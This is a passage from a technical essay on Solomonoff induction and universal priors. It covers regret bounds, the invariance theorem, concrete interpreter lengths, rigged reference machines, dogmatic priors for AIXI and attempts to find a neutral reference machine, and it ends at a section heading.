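This comparison doesn't guarantee that M will do better than coin-flipping over the first 10^9 binary observations. Coin-flipping loses exactly 10^9 bits on them, and the limit on M's loss would be at least that high even if the expert predicted every bit with certainty. At one observation per second, 10^9 observations take almost 32 years. A more realistic expert might gain a tenth of a bit per observation over coin-flipping. The comparison would then guarantee M no gain until after 10^10 observations, or 317 years.

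Hutter counts a constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. The simulated expert's constant of about 10^9 falls just within his most generous limit, since 2^30 is slightly more than 10^9. That limit is fair for a theorem about endless sequences, but a guarantee with a constant that large doesn't determine which predictor wins a contest over a few thousand forecasts.

M may still do well on those forecasts, because the same theorem also applies to every simpler predictor. If the expert gains 300,000 bits over a million observations and a 10,000-bit statistical rule gains 200,000, then M gains at least 190,000. M's guaranteed performance depends on whichever predictor has the lowest sum of loss and description length. The theorem doesn't guarantee that M will match the part of the expert's advantage that no short rule reproduces.

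The comparison also treats the two forecasters unequally, because much of the expert's program consists of things the expert learned from experience. Hutter suggests that we can obtain a personal prior by updating the universal prior on everything the person has observed. If M receives the expert's past observations before the contest begins, predictors that resemble the expert may already have gained a lot of weight. The three-line proof can start at any point in the sequence, with the current weights replacing the original ones, so the remaining regret may be far below 10^9 bits. The reduction depends on how much of the expert's skill those observations can account for.

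A predictor that only approximates M has a much weaker guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider predictors whose expected log loss on data drawn from a universal mixture is at most η bits above the mixture's own. On a process of complexity K, such a predictor's total squared error can be on the order of K + η × 2^K. Li and Teng prove that the second term, which grows exponentially with K, is unavoidable for infinitely many processes.

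The construction spoils forecasts on sequences that the mixture considers very improbable. Suppose the mixture gives the opening of a deterministic sequence a probability of 2^-20. Replacing a later forecast on this sequence with 50 per cent raises the average loss by at most 2^-20 bits, because data drawn from the mixture rarely follow the sequence. With an allowance of one bit, we can therefore spoil 1,048,576 forecasts. On the sequence itself, these forecasts together add 262,144 to the squared error under the half-ln-2 convention, whereas the exact bound for a 20-bit law is about 7.

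When Li and Teng average over processes according to their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of η. An approximation can therefore be excellent for most data that the prior makes likely and still fail badly on one particular process. Nobody can run M itself, and we cannot assume that a practical substitute will lose as little as M does while learning a complex law, even if the substitute is very close to M on average.

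### The shortest program and the sum of all programs

Occam's razor seems to recommend finding the shortest program that fits the data and predicting with that, which is simpler than M's sum over all programs. Hutter (2005) compares the two methods in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He defines m(x) as 2^-Km(x), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, and predicts by the ratio m(xy)/m(x), just as one does with M.

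M and m are numerically very close. For typical data from a computable process, the gap between their logarithms stays below a constant however long the data become. Both also dominate every computable process, so one might expect them to predict almost equally well.

On deterministic computable sequences, m converges to the right predictions. The ratio for the bit that comes next approaches 1 quickly, although the ratio for the wrong bit may fall to zero slowly. In probabilistic environments, however, m may never converge to the right predictions. Program lengths are whole numbers, so m's ratios can only be 1, ½, ¼ and so on. If a process produces 1s with a probability of one third, no sequence of such ratios can converge to one third.

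Another of Hutter's examples shows that rounding is only part of the problem. In it, a machine copies its input after an initial 1, but outputs the copied bits only when it reads a 0. Suppose we have seen n random bits x. The shortest input that makes the output continue with a 0 is 1, then x, then 0, which is n + 2 bits. The shortest input that makes it continue with a 1 is 1, then x, then 10, which is n + 3 bits. The shortest programs therefore favour a 0 by two to one, even though the data come from a fair coin.

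The bias disappears if we add up the weights of all the programs, because the shortest program provides only half the evidence for a 1. The output also continues with a 1 if x is followed by 110, 1110 or any longer run of this kind. Each of these inputs has half the weight of the one before, and together with the shortest one they have exactly the weight of the single input that produces a 0.

The bias can lead to bad decisions indefinitely. In Hutter's example, wrongly predicting a 0 gives a loss of 1, and wrongly predicting a 1 gives a loss of two thirds. With a fair coin, always predicting a 1 is best, with an average loss of one third. A forecaster who relies on m always predicts a 0 and has an average loss of one half. Hutter then makes the machine universal by adding other programs, each preceded by a long marker. With high probability this doesn't change the result, because no program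 can compress random data enough to make up for the marker's length.

The regret theorem does not guarantee that m predicts well, because m is not a proper assignment of probabilities. On the copying machine, after data that end in a 1, the ratios for 0 and 1 are 1 and ½, which add up to 1½. A predictor whose ratios can add up to more than 1 can give high ratios both to what happens and to what doesn't, so a low total loss no longer means that its forecasts are good. Hutter does not claim that m fails on sequences found in practice, and he thinks mild extra assumptions may be enough to make it work. But the proofs for M depend on keeping all the explanations that fit, so they do not justify keeping only the simplest one.

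### Does simplicity earn the guarantee?

The three-line proof doesn't use program length. It only requires every predictor on the list to have a positive weight. Sterkenburg based a criticism on this in a 2016 article, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, and repeats it in his 2026 chapter. M is reliable because of dominance. Since dominance doesn't depend on how we describe M, he concludes that "it is not clear what Occam's razor adds".

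The criticism rests on a representation theorem from Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, which compares two ways of defining a universal prior. One feeds random bits to a universal machine, as in the definition of M. The other takes a weighted mixture of all the semimeasures that can be approached from below, with any positive weights that can also be approached from below. Earlier work had shown that priors of the two kinds match to within constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that the two classes are identical, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

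One direction is easy because each program for a universal machine consists of a code for some other machine followed by that machine's input. Grouping the programs by code shows that M is a mixture in which each machine's weight is 2 to the power of minus its code length.

In the other direction, we start with arbitrary weights and construct a machine to fit them. We write each weight as a sum of powers of one half. A weight of 3/8, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so we give that process one code of two bits and another of three. As long as the weights add up to at most 1, there are enough prefix-free codes for every process. This machine is universal, and given fair coin tosses as input, it produces exactly the mixture we started with. A process has a short code on this machine exactly when it has a large weight, so even a process that we would normally describe in a billion bits has a two-bit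 code if we give it a weight of 1/4.

Sterkenburg's version of the theorem also allows sources of input other than a fair coin. Suppose the input comes from a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of 35 per cent and one of three 0s has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the longer program gets far more weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields the same class of priors as the fair one. So does any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. We can therefore describe every universal prior without saying that short programs have more weight.

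Wood and colleagues also show that some priors outside this class are dominant. Every universal mixture loses some probability at each step. They alter the start of a dominant prior so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly one half, which leaves no loss at the first step. The altered prior still dominates, but no universal machine with random input can produce it. The example is artificial, since it changes little beyond the first bit, but it confirms that dominance is the more general property. The failure of m shows that dominance provides the guarantee only if the probabilities of a sequence's continuations never add up to more than the probability of the sequence itself, a condition Sterkenburg's argument takes for granted.

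Defenders of Occam's razor can reply that dominance guarantees only a finite loss for each process, and that the weights determine how large it is. Suppose, as in the finite universe from the previous section, that there are 2^1,000 possible rules, each with its own 1,000-bit string. If all have equal weight, a predictor can lose up to 1,000 bits learning any of them, even "always 1". If we instead weight the rules by the length of their prefix-free programs, the limit for each rule is the length of its shortest program. A rule with no shorter description needs its 1,000 bits, 21 more to encode the string's length, and perhaps an 8-bit instruction, for a total of 1,029. "Always 1" might need only 15. Favoring short programs then raises the maximum loss by 29 bits for the most complex rules and lowers it by 985 bits for the simplest.

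This tradeoff is worth making even for someone who thinks the true rule is probably complex. It also settles part of the disagreement about finite universes, because a predictor there learns simple rules much more slowly without a preference for simplicity.

Hutter's 2007 paper gives a more general reply, that other weights cannot give essentially better bounds than 2^-K if a short program can compute them. Any computable weights give a way to describe a process of weight w in about −log2 w bits. The reference machine can read this description if we put the program for the weights in front of it. K therefore exceeds −log2 w by at most roughly the length of that program, so the other weights cannot lower the bound for any process by more than this.

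Hutter's result depends heavily on the condition that the program for the weights is short. We could give half of all the weight to a single billion-bit process and divide the other half in the usual way. The predictor would then lose one bit instead of a billion while learning the favoured process, and one bit more than before while learning any other. This does not contradict Hutter's result, because a program for these weights has to include the billion-bit process and so is not short. But a forecaster with good reason to expect that process could save nearly a billion bits by using these weights, and would risk losing only one extra bit.

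Sterkenburg answers that every computable predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length. He argues that the advice to give simple hypotheses more weight is empty unless we can say which measure is right.

So Sterkenburg is right about whether M eventually learns a process, and his opponents are right that the weights control how much it may lose before then. For a finite record, that loss can matter more than whether M eventually learns. After 1,000 binary observations, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 985 bits if the data follow the 15-bit rule, but no gain if they follow a 1,029-bit rule.

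## Measuring how far a change of machine moves the result

A program's length depends on the reference machine. "Always 1" might take 15 bits on a machine with an instruction for repetition and several hundred on a machine without one, and M's guaranteed loss on a long run of 1s changes accordingly. The invariance theorem limits such differences to a constant that depends on the two machines. To judge an argument from simplicity, we need to know how large that constant can be and how much data it takes to overcome it.

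### The invariance theorem

Let A and B be two reference machines, and let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the complexity of a string x on each. Because A is universal, some fixed string of bits makes it treat everything that follows as a program for B. This string is an interpreter for B, and we can call the length of the shortest one a. Similarly, let b be the length of the shortest interpreter that lets B run A's programs. These are the two translation constants, and they need not be equal. The theorem states that, for every string x,

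K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + a, and K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + b.

The proof of the left-hand inequality takes three steps:

1. Take the shortest program that makes B print x. Its length is K_B(x).
2. Put the interpreter for B in front of it. A now prints x too, from a program of K_B(x) + a bits.
3. The shortest program for x on A cannot be longer than this one, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) + a.

Swapping the machines proves the other inequality. The interpreter is the same for every string, so its length does not grow with the data.

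The two universal priors are related in the same way. If we feed A coin tosses, they begin with the interpreter for B with probability 2^-a, and in that case A then behaves exactly like B fed coin tosses. M_A(x) is therefore at least 2^-a × M_B(x), and the regret of M_A against M_B is at most a bits on any sequence. If a is 300, a forecaster who uses M_A loses at most 300 bits more over a million forecasts than one who uses M_B, or an average of 0.0003 bits per forecast.

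Even when the average is small, the two forecasters can disagree about a particular bit. M_A can understate the probability of a 1 by a factor of up to 2^a and overstate that of a 0 by a factor of up to 2^b, so their odds for the next bit can differ by a factor of up to 2^(a+b). With constants of 300 and 400 bits, this limit is about 5 × 10^210, too large to restrict the odds in practice.

As the record grows, its complexities per bit on any two fixed machines approach each other, and Sterkenburg accepts that in this sense the choice of machine does not matter. If the data come from a computable process, the forecasts of both priors also approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other, with probability 1. But he notes that for any two universal priors of this kind, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. This does not contradict the theorem, because two forecasters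 can disagree forever without either doing much worse overall, as long as each one's gains on some bits offset its losses on others.

The theorem also doesn't cover choosing actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on the forecasts of a universal prior.

### Fixing the string before the machine

These guarantees assume that we choose the machines before we see the data. Sterkenburg warns that if we choose them after fixing a particular string, the difference between its complexities on the two machines "can be literally anything".

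Suppose a million-bit string x has no short program on a universal machine A. We can build a machine B that prints x if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as a program for A. B is also universal, since it can run any program for A with one extra bit in front, but the complexity of x is about a million bits on A and one bit on B.

We can also make a simple string complex. Suppose a machine runs A's programs after an initial 1, but outputs nothing when the result is the string 0101. To get 0101, we have to start the program with a billion 0s, which switch off the check. This machine is also universal. Its complexities for all other strings are at most one bit higher than A's, but its complexity for 0101 is more than a billion bits.

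The invariance theorem holds for both machines because their translation constants are enormous. An interpreter that lets A run B's programs has to contain x, so it is about a million bits long. The machine that withholds 0101 needs the billion 0s before it can run every program for A correctly. In general, if a string's complexity differs by g bits between two machines, one of the translation constants must be at least g.

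How much an additive constant matters depends on whether the machine or the record of data is fixed first. Suppose one person claims that a regular signal is simple and a sceptic denies it. If the sceptic has to name a machine first, the defender can extend the record until the constant is negligible compared with the saving in description length. If the record is already complete, the sceptic can look for a machine on which it is complex. Most real disputes are closer to the second case, because the record is finite and both sides have seen it.

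### When a ranking survives

The theorem applies to processes as well as strings, because an interpreter can also translate a program that specifies a rule. This lets us work out when a change of machine might reverse the ranking of two hypotheses.

Suppose that hypothesis H is simpler than its rival R by g bits on machine A. On B, the complexity of H is at most b bits higher than on A. The complexity of R is at most a bits lower, since otherwise A could use B's program for R, preceded by the interpreter, and beat its own shortest program. H's lead on B is therefore at least

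g − (a + b).

The theorem guarantees that the ranking survives a change of machine only if the lead exceeds the sum of the two translation constants. Exceeding the larger constant alone is not enough, because the change can raise one complexity and lower the other.

For example, suppose H takes 1,000 bits on A and R takes 1,600, and let b be 400 and a be 300. On B, H may take as many as 1,400 bits and R as few as 1,300, so H's lead of 600 bits could become a deficit of 100. With these constants, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a lead below 700 bits survives the change of machine. A lead of 600 bits on A gives prior odds of about 4 × 10^180 to 1, so even odds that large on one machine don't guarantee the same ranking on another.

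The rule describes the worst case. If B's shortest programs for both hypotheses were A's programs preceded by the interpreter, both would be 400 bits longer and the lead would stay at 600. The lead shrinks only to the extent that B has a shortcut for R that it lacks for H. Anyone who claims that a change of machine would reverse a ranking should therefore be able to identify the shortcut. Claiming that a ranking below the threshold is robust requires arguing that no reasonable machine has such a shortcut, and the invariance theorem does not help with that.

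### How much data makes up a deficit

A true hypothesis that starts behind on an unsuitable machine can catch up if its rival predicts less well. The number of observations this takes is the deficit in bits divided by the average number of bits the true hypothesis gains on its rival per observation.

Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a rival hypothesis gives heads 50 per cent. The true hypothesis gains log2(0.6/0.5), or 0.263 bits, on each head and loses log2(0.5/0.4), or 0.322 bits, on each tail. The average gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.029 bits per toss. At that rate, making up a deficit of 700 bits takes about 24,100 tosses.

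The exact number of tosses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,500. The odds are even when the true hypothesis catches up, and another 344 tosses, on average, bring them to 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

The closer the rival's forecasts are to the truth, the longer this takes:

| True chance of heads | Average gain on a fair-coin rival, in bits per toss | Tosses to make up 700 bits |
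|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 700 |
| 90 per cent | 0.531 | 1,320 |
| 75 per cent | 0.189 | 3,710 |
| 60 per cent | 0.029 | 24,100 |
| 51 per cent | 0.00029 | 2.4 million |

For small differences, the gain per toss is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of tosses needed. The same 700 bits therefore hardly matter when one hypothesis predicts a long record perfectly and the other treats it as noise, but may outweigh all the data anyone will collect when two statistical models of the same data differ by a percentage point.

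### The lengths of actual interpreters

The constants of 300 and 400 bits are invented, but we can check whether they are realistic. Most theorems in the field are stated with the constant as O(1), without a value. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* describes an alternative called concrete algorithmic information theory, in which researchers study particular machines and prove numerical bounds.

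Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) supplied compact machines for this purpose. Lambda calculus is a notation in which programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. Tromp writes it in bits, using 00 to define a function, 01 to apply one function to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged takes four bits, 0010. Tromp's later description of the language, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a universal machine that reads and runs such programs. Written in the language itself, this machine takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

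A constant of this size exceeds the complexity of some interesting objects. The same language has a 167-bit program that generates the prime numbers as an endless sequence with a 1 at every prime position. If another machine needed a 232-bit interpreter to run this program, the interpreter would be longer than the program. The problem is worse for short strings. Tromp shows that if programs don't have to mark their own end, every string has a program at most four bits longer than itself. The complexities of all 20-bit strings therefore lie between 0 and 24 bits, and a constant of a few hundred bits is too large to guarantee that any two of them keep their order on another machine.

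The 232 bits are only a rough guide to a translation constant, because a machine needs no interpreter to run its own programs. The length of a self-interpreter is also easy to manipulate. Lynn's *Combinator Golf* gives a self-interpreter of 236 bits for a related kind of language, whose programs combine six basic functions, compared with Tromp's 263 bits for a language of the same kind. Lynn notes that adding the interpreter itself to the basic functions and giving it the shortest code reduces its length to one bit, which is the same trick as building the string x into machine B.

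Interpreters between different languages are better evidence. Tromp gives an 829-bit interpreter written in a version of binary lambda calculus that handles whole bytes. It runs Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. He gives no figure for an interpreter in the opposite direction, which he leaves as an exercise "for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". So even for two languages this small, we have only one of the two numbers that the ranking rule requires. The 829 bits alone correspond to about 28,500 tosses of the 60 per cent coin.

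Justine (2022) presents a 383-byte (3,064-bit) interpreter for binary lambda calculus and suggests attaching it to compressed files so that anyone could unpack them without installing anything. An ordinary computer can therefore run programs in this language with a fixed overhead of about 3,000 bits. That overhead is negligible for most files but about four times the 700 bits in the coin example. Justine also reports a self-interpreter of 21.25 bytes (170 bits), which is 62 bits shorter than Tromp's universal machine. Published lengths are only upper limits on the constants, since someone may find a shorter program.

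Smaller choices, such as whether programs have to mark their own end, can matter as much as the choice of language. Tromp's upper bound on the complexity of a string is its length plus four bits if programs don't have to mark their end. Under the definition of K, which requires them to, the bound becomes the length of a code that shows where the string ends, plus 338 bits. He also shows that the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the complexity of the first, plus the complexity of the second given a shortest program for the first, plus 657 bits. An argument that uses several such theorems has to add up their constants.

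Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits therefore looks about right for small languages but somewhat low for the step from lambda calculus to a real computer.

### Green until time t, then blue

In the coin example, each toss gives some evidence about which hypothesis is right. But some hypotheses make identical predictions until a particular moment, and no amount of data from before that moment can make up for a lower prior probability.

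The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s. Suppose every emerald we have examined was green. One hypothesis is that emeralds are always green, and another is that they are green until time t and blue afterwards. Both give every observation before t a probability of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. A single observation after t would refute one of them, but we need the forecast before that observation.

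On an ordinary machine, the prior favours "always green" because the switching program has to specify t. Suppose "always green" takes 15 bits and the switching program takes 35 bits plus a code for t. The present age of the universe in seconds has 59 binary digits. The self-delimiting code from the start of the report adds 13 bits to mark the end, for a total of 72. The switching program therefore takes at most 107 bits for a t of that size, or 92 more than "always green". If t is a round number, the difference may be much smaller.

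A lead of 92 bits gives "always green" odds of about 5 × 10^27 to 1, but the ranking rule requires a lead of 700 bits when the constants are 300 and 400. The lead would exceed 700 bits only if describing t took more than 680 bits, and numbers that take that many bits to describe are larger than 10^190. So for any switch that could occur within a realistic period, the invariance theorem does not rule out that another machine reverses the ranking. We can easily build such a machine by giving it a short instruction for "green until t, then blue", with t built in.

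But no machine can do this for every t. A universal machine must have some program for "always green", which gives that hypothesis a positive weight w. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. If "always green" takes 15 bits, at most 32,767 switching times can match or exceed its weight, and it has a higher weight than each of the others.

This limit rises rapidly as "always green" becomes more complex. If B needs a 400-bit interpreter to run A's 15-bit program, "always green" may take 415 bits on B. Up to about 2^415 switching times could then have at least as much weight, enough to include every moment of practical interest.

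The number of wrong forecasts has a much lower limit. By the halving argument of the previous section, a forecaster who uses M_B and sees only green can wrongly predict blue at most 415 times. Some machines come close to this limit. If a machine gives a switch at the first observation a weight of one half, a switch at the second a quarter, and so on for 415 observations, a forecaster who uses it will consider blue about as likely as green at each of those observations.

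Past observations eliminate every switch that should already have happened, but they cannot change the odds between "always green" and a switch at one particular future time. The total weight of the remaining switches shrinks towards zero, while "always green" keeps its weight. On any machine, a forecaster who keeps seeing green will therefore eventually expect green with near certainty. The theorem gives no time by which this must happen, so if someone needs a forecast for only one particular t, that forecast may be among the few hundred mistakes the theorem permits.

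### A natural prior that is not invariant

So far we have measured each hypothesis by its shortest program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead weights each hypothesis by the total probability of all its descriptions, which Lang calls the "a priori prior". This prior is not invariant under a change of machine, even up to a constant factor.

Lang credits the argument to Cole Wyeth. Take a universal machine U whose programs begin with a description of a process, followed by random bits that the process uses. Now build a machine W that accepts a description only if it appears twice in a row, and that prints nothing otherwise. W is still universal because every process has a description on it. But a process whose only description on U takes 100 bits now needs about 200, and one that took 1,000 bits needs about 2,000. Their weights fall by factors of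 about 2^100 and 2^1,000. Since there are processes with descriptions of any length, no constant can cover all the reductions. (The doubled descriptions have slightly different end markers, which adds a logarithmic error that Lang expects to make no difference.)

The order of two hypotheses can change too. Suppose P has one description of 100 bits on U, Q has 2^30 descriptions of 120 bits each, and we can ignore all their longer descriptions. P's weight is 2^-100 and Q's is 2^-90, so Q leads by 10 bits. On W, each of these descriptions is twice as long. P's weight is now about 2^-200 and Q's is about 2^30 × 2^-240, or 2^-210, so P leads by 10 bits. Doubling the lengths reduces Q's weight by a larger factor because that weight comes from many longer descriptions.

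This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which guarantees that M_W gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability M_U gives it. One of the processes that W can run is the machine U, fed with random bits. We have to write the description of U twice, but this adds only a fixed length, and everything after it can be an ordinary program for U with nothing doubled. W therefore predicts almost as well as U in the long run. In the a priori prior, the result counts toward the process "run U on random bits" instead of the particular process that U simulates.

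In a reply to a commenter, Lang illustrates this ambiguity with three hypotheses, one of which is an even mixture of the other two. A prior that gives each hypothesis a weight of one third makes the same forecasts as a prior that gives one half to each of the unmixed hypotheses and nothing to the mixture. The forecasts therefore don't determine how much weight each hypothesis has.

The more usual prior takes a fixed, numbered list of all the processes and gives each a weight of 2^-K, where K is the complexity of its number. Changing the machine on which we measure K changes each weight by at most a constant factor, so the ranking rule applies. Lang accepts that this makes the prior the better basis for further theory, but considers it less natural because it needs a second reference machine and because many other sets of weights would produce the same forecasts up to a constant factor.

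This choice makes little difference to forecasts of the next observation beyond the constants we already have. It matters more when we ask which law of nature is more probable before we have any evidence. Anyone who claims that one law is more probable than another has to specify both the machine and how the prior divides its weight among laws. If they choose the a priori prior, no pair of translation constants can show that the ranking would stay the same on a different machine.

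## Choosing a reference machine

The invariance theorem holds for every universal machine, including those built to favour a particular hypothesis. Anyone who ranks hypotheses by simplicity therefore has to justify their choice of machine. How serious this problem is depends on how much damage a bad choice can do and whether there is a good way to choose.

### Building a rigged machine

Suppose someone wants a universal prior to favour F, a hypothesis that takes thousands of bits on an ordinary machine A. They can build a machine B with these rules:

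1. If the program begins with a 0, B runs F. F now has a one-bit program and a weight of one half.
2. If the program begins with a 1 followed by 979 zeros, B runs whatever comes next as a program for A.
3. B prints nothing for any other program.

B is universal because it can run every program for A after a 980-bit prefix. But a law that takes 20 bits on A takes 1,000 bits on B. F's program is 999 bits shorter than that, so the prior odds favor F over the law by about 5 × 10^300 to 1.

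This lead of 999 bits causes only one wrong guess if F predicts every bit with certainty. The first time F is wrong, its weight falls to zero. B has multiplied the weights of all the other hypotheses by the same factor, 2^-980, which cancels when we rescale them to add up to 1. From then on, M_B and M_A give exactly the same forecasts.

To cause more prediction errors, the machine must have many false hypotheses that fail one at a time, like the switching times in the emerald example. Let y be an endless sequence that a 20-bit program generates on A. On a new machine C, for every i from 1 to 1,000, a program of i − 1 ones followed by a zero prints the first i − 1 bits of y and then the wrong bit. If a program begins with 1,000 ones, C runs the remaining bits as a program on A.

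If the data are y, a forecaster who uses M_C initially gives weight one half to the hypothesis that gets the first bit wrong. All the others together weigh less than that, so the first guess is wrong. The first bit eliminates that hypothesis, but the next one now has more than half of the remaining weight, so the second guess is wrong too. After 1,000 wrong guesses, the false hypotheses run out and the forecaster continues exactly as it would on A.

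### What the rigging costs

A translation constant must be at least 980 bits to allow 1,000 wrong guesses on y. By the mistake bound, a forecaster who uses M_C makes at most as many wrong guesses on y as y's complexity on C in bits, so that complexity must be at least 1,000 bits. By the invariance theorem, it is at most 20 bits plus the length of C's interpreter for A, so the interpreter must have at least 980 bits. C's interpreter has 1,000 bits, 20 more than this lower bound.

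In general, if a machine causes W wrong guesses on a sequence whose complexity on A is K, its interpreter for A's programs must be at least W − K bits long. Rigging the machine through many small changes doesn't avoid this bound. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), proves that if C runs D with a p-bit interpreter and D runs A with a q-bit one, C can run A with an interpreter of at most p + q bits. If ten steps lead from C to A, at least one of them must therefore need an interpreter of 98 bits or more.

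However, the interpreter is long in only one direction. An interpreter that lets A run C's programs has to include the 20-bit program for y, the number 1,000 and instructions for the list of false hypotheses, perhaps a few hundred bits in all. A rigged machine can therefore be quite simple to describe.

### When the forecaster also acts

When a forecaster also has to choose actions, much less rigging of the reference machine can do permanent damage. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter study AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward under a universal prior over environments, with later rewards discounted.

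A "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Half of the prior's weight goes to a punishing environment. This environment behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture gets a much smaller weight, say one thousandth of the punishing environment's.

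While the agent follows the policy, the two give identical predictions, so their odds stay at 1,000 to 1. The agent expects any deviation to earn at most about 0.1 per cent of the maximum reward. If it expects more than that from following the policy, it will never deviate, and so will never discover that the punishment doesn't exist.

In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI may stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. If the agent cares only about the next reward, it does predict well, because no later punishment can deter it. Leike and Hutter also consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal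 prior gives it almost the highest possible score.

For their "indifference prior", they consider an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. They build a machine whose m extra input bits determine which of the agent's actions it reverses. Since the bits are random, every policy has the same expected reward.

This machine needs m bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, so its translation constant is large if the agent has a long life. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about ten bits if the weights differ by a factor of 1,000. A constant of ten bits is negligible for a forecaster, but it can be enough to stop an agent from ever trying a better policy.

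A forecaster who only watches sees the next bit whatever the forecast was, so any hypothesis that predicts worse than the others loses weight. A false hypothesis can keep its weight only if it keeps predicting well, and then it does little harm to the forecasts. The punishing environment is wrong only about what would happen after actions that the agent never takes, so no observation counts against it. As Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never learn about better policies.

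Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method that, on average over time, approaches the best achievable reward whichever universal machine is used. But it needs so much exploration that the agent must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A passive forecaster's recovery therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent using the same prior will recover.

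### Looking for a neutral machine

We could exclude rigged machines if we could identify a neutral one. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone has agreed on in advance. They argue that a machine with a built-in bias towards a complex string could not have a short interpreter, because the interpreter would have to contain the string.

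Häggström (2013), in *Artificial intelligence and Solomonoff induction*, objects that this is circular, because we need the agreed machine to test the others but have no test for the agreed machine itself. He compares it to explaining the existence of everything by a creator without asking who created the creator. Hutter replied that he had no time for blog discussions and asked to hear of any better solution that withstood similar scrutiny. Häggström reasonably found this unsatisfactory, since an objection to a test can be right even if nobody has a better test. By 2015 Hutter had accepted much the same point, writing with Leike that the requirement "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine".

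Even with an agreed machine, the test misses some kinds of rigging. It catches the machine from the previous section that prints a million-bit random string from a one-bit program. But C, which causes 1,000 wrong guesses, might pass with an interpreter of a few hundred bits. We can catch C by also requiring a short interpreter in the other direction, an option Leike and Hutter mention. This still doesn't exclude a dogmatic prior built around a simple policy, because the interpreters are short in both directions.

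For passive forecasting, the two requirements together limit the damage, but only loosely. Suppose we accept every machine that is within 300 bits of the agreed one in both directions. An interpreter for one accepted machine on another may then need 600 bits. By the ranking rule of the previous section, a hypothesis that leads on one accepted machine is sure to lead on all of them only if its lead exceeds 1,200 bits.

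Choosing the smallest universal machine instead, on the grounds that it has the least room for built-in preferences, doesn't solve the problem. We measure a machine's size in some language, and we would have to choose that language too. Changing the language can easily change which machine is smallest, just as the self-interpreter shrinks to one bit in a language that includes it as a basic function. A small machine also need not be neutral, because describing C takes only a few hundred bits more than describing A.

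*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) tries to avoid choosing a language by proposing the universe itself as the reference machine. It measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. But we need the laws of physics to work out how small a machine can be, so the measure is awkward to use when we are trying to infer those laws.

### Averaging over machines

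Müller proposed using all the universal machines and giving the unnatural ones little weight. The machine with the built-in random string, for example, can easily imitate an ordinary machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, we might be able to recognise them by how rarely other machines imitate them by chance.

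He turned this into a random walk. We feed one random bit to a universal machine. It then responds to all further input as some machine would from the start, so we move to that machine and repeat. If only one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine, we choose that bit. If the walk eventually spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine, we could use these fractions as weights to average the machines' universal priors.

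Müller proved that no such fractions exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an infinite series of machines, V1, V2, V3, ..., where Vi starts by reading i bits. If all i bits are zeros, Vi then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it behaves like the next machine in the series. Each Vi is universal because an input that starts with i zeros makes it behave like an ordinary universal machine.

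The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at V1, 1/4 at V2, 1/8 at V3, and so on. A walk that reaches V1 therefore has a probability of ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.289, of continuing along the series for ever and never returning to any machine it has visited. A walk that can do this has no stable long-run fractions, so it provides no weights for averaging.

Müller also gives a more general argument, based on renaming the outputs. Suppose we change every machine so that it prints the million-bit random string whenever it would have printed a million zeros, and vice versa. This doesn't change which machines can imitate which, or how many bits they need. The walk would therefore have to give an ordinary machine the same weight as its renamed version, on which the random string is simple and the row of zeros is complex. There are infinitely many ways to rename the outputs, so infinitely many machines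 would need equal weights, and these could not add up to 1. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable fractions. In his example, every machine in the set switches to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen string of bits appears in its input. If the string has two bits, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But these weights depend on which machine and string we chose, so we have replaced the choice of a machine with the choice of a set.

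### What converges

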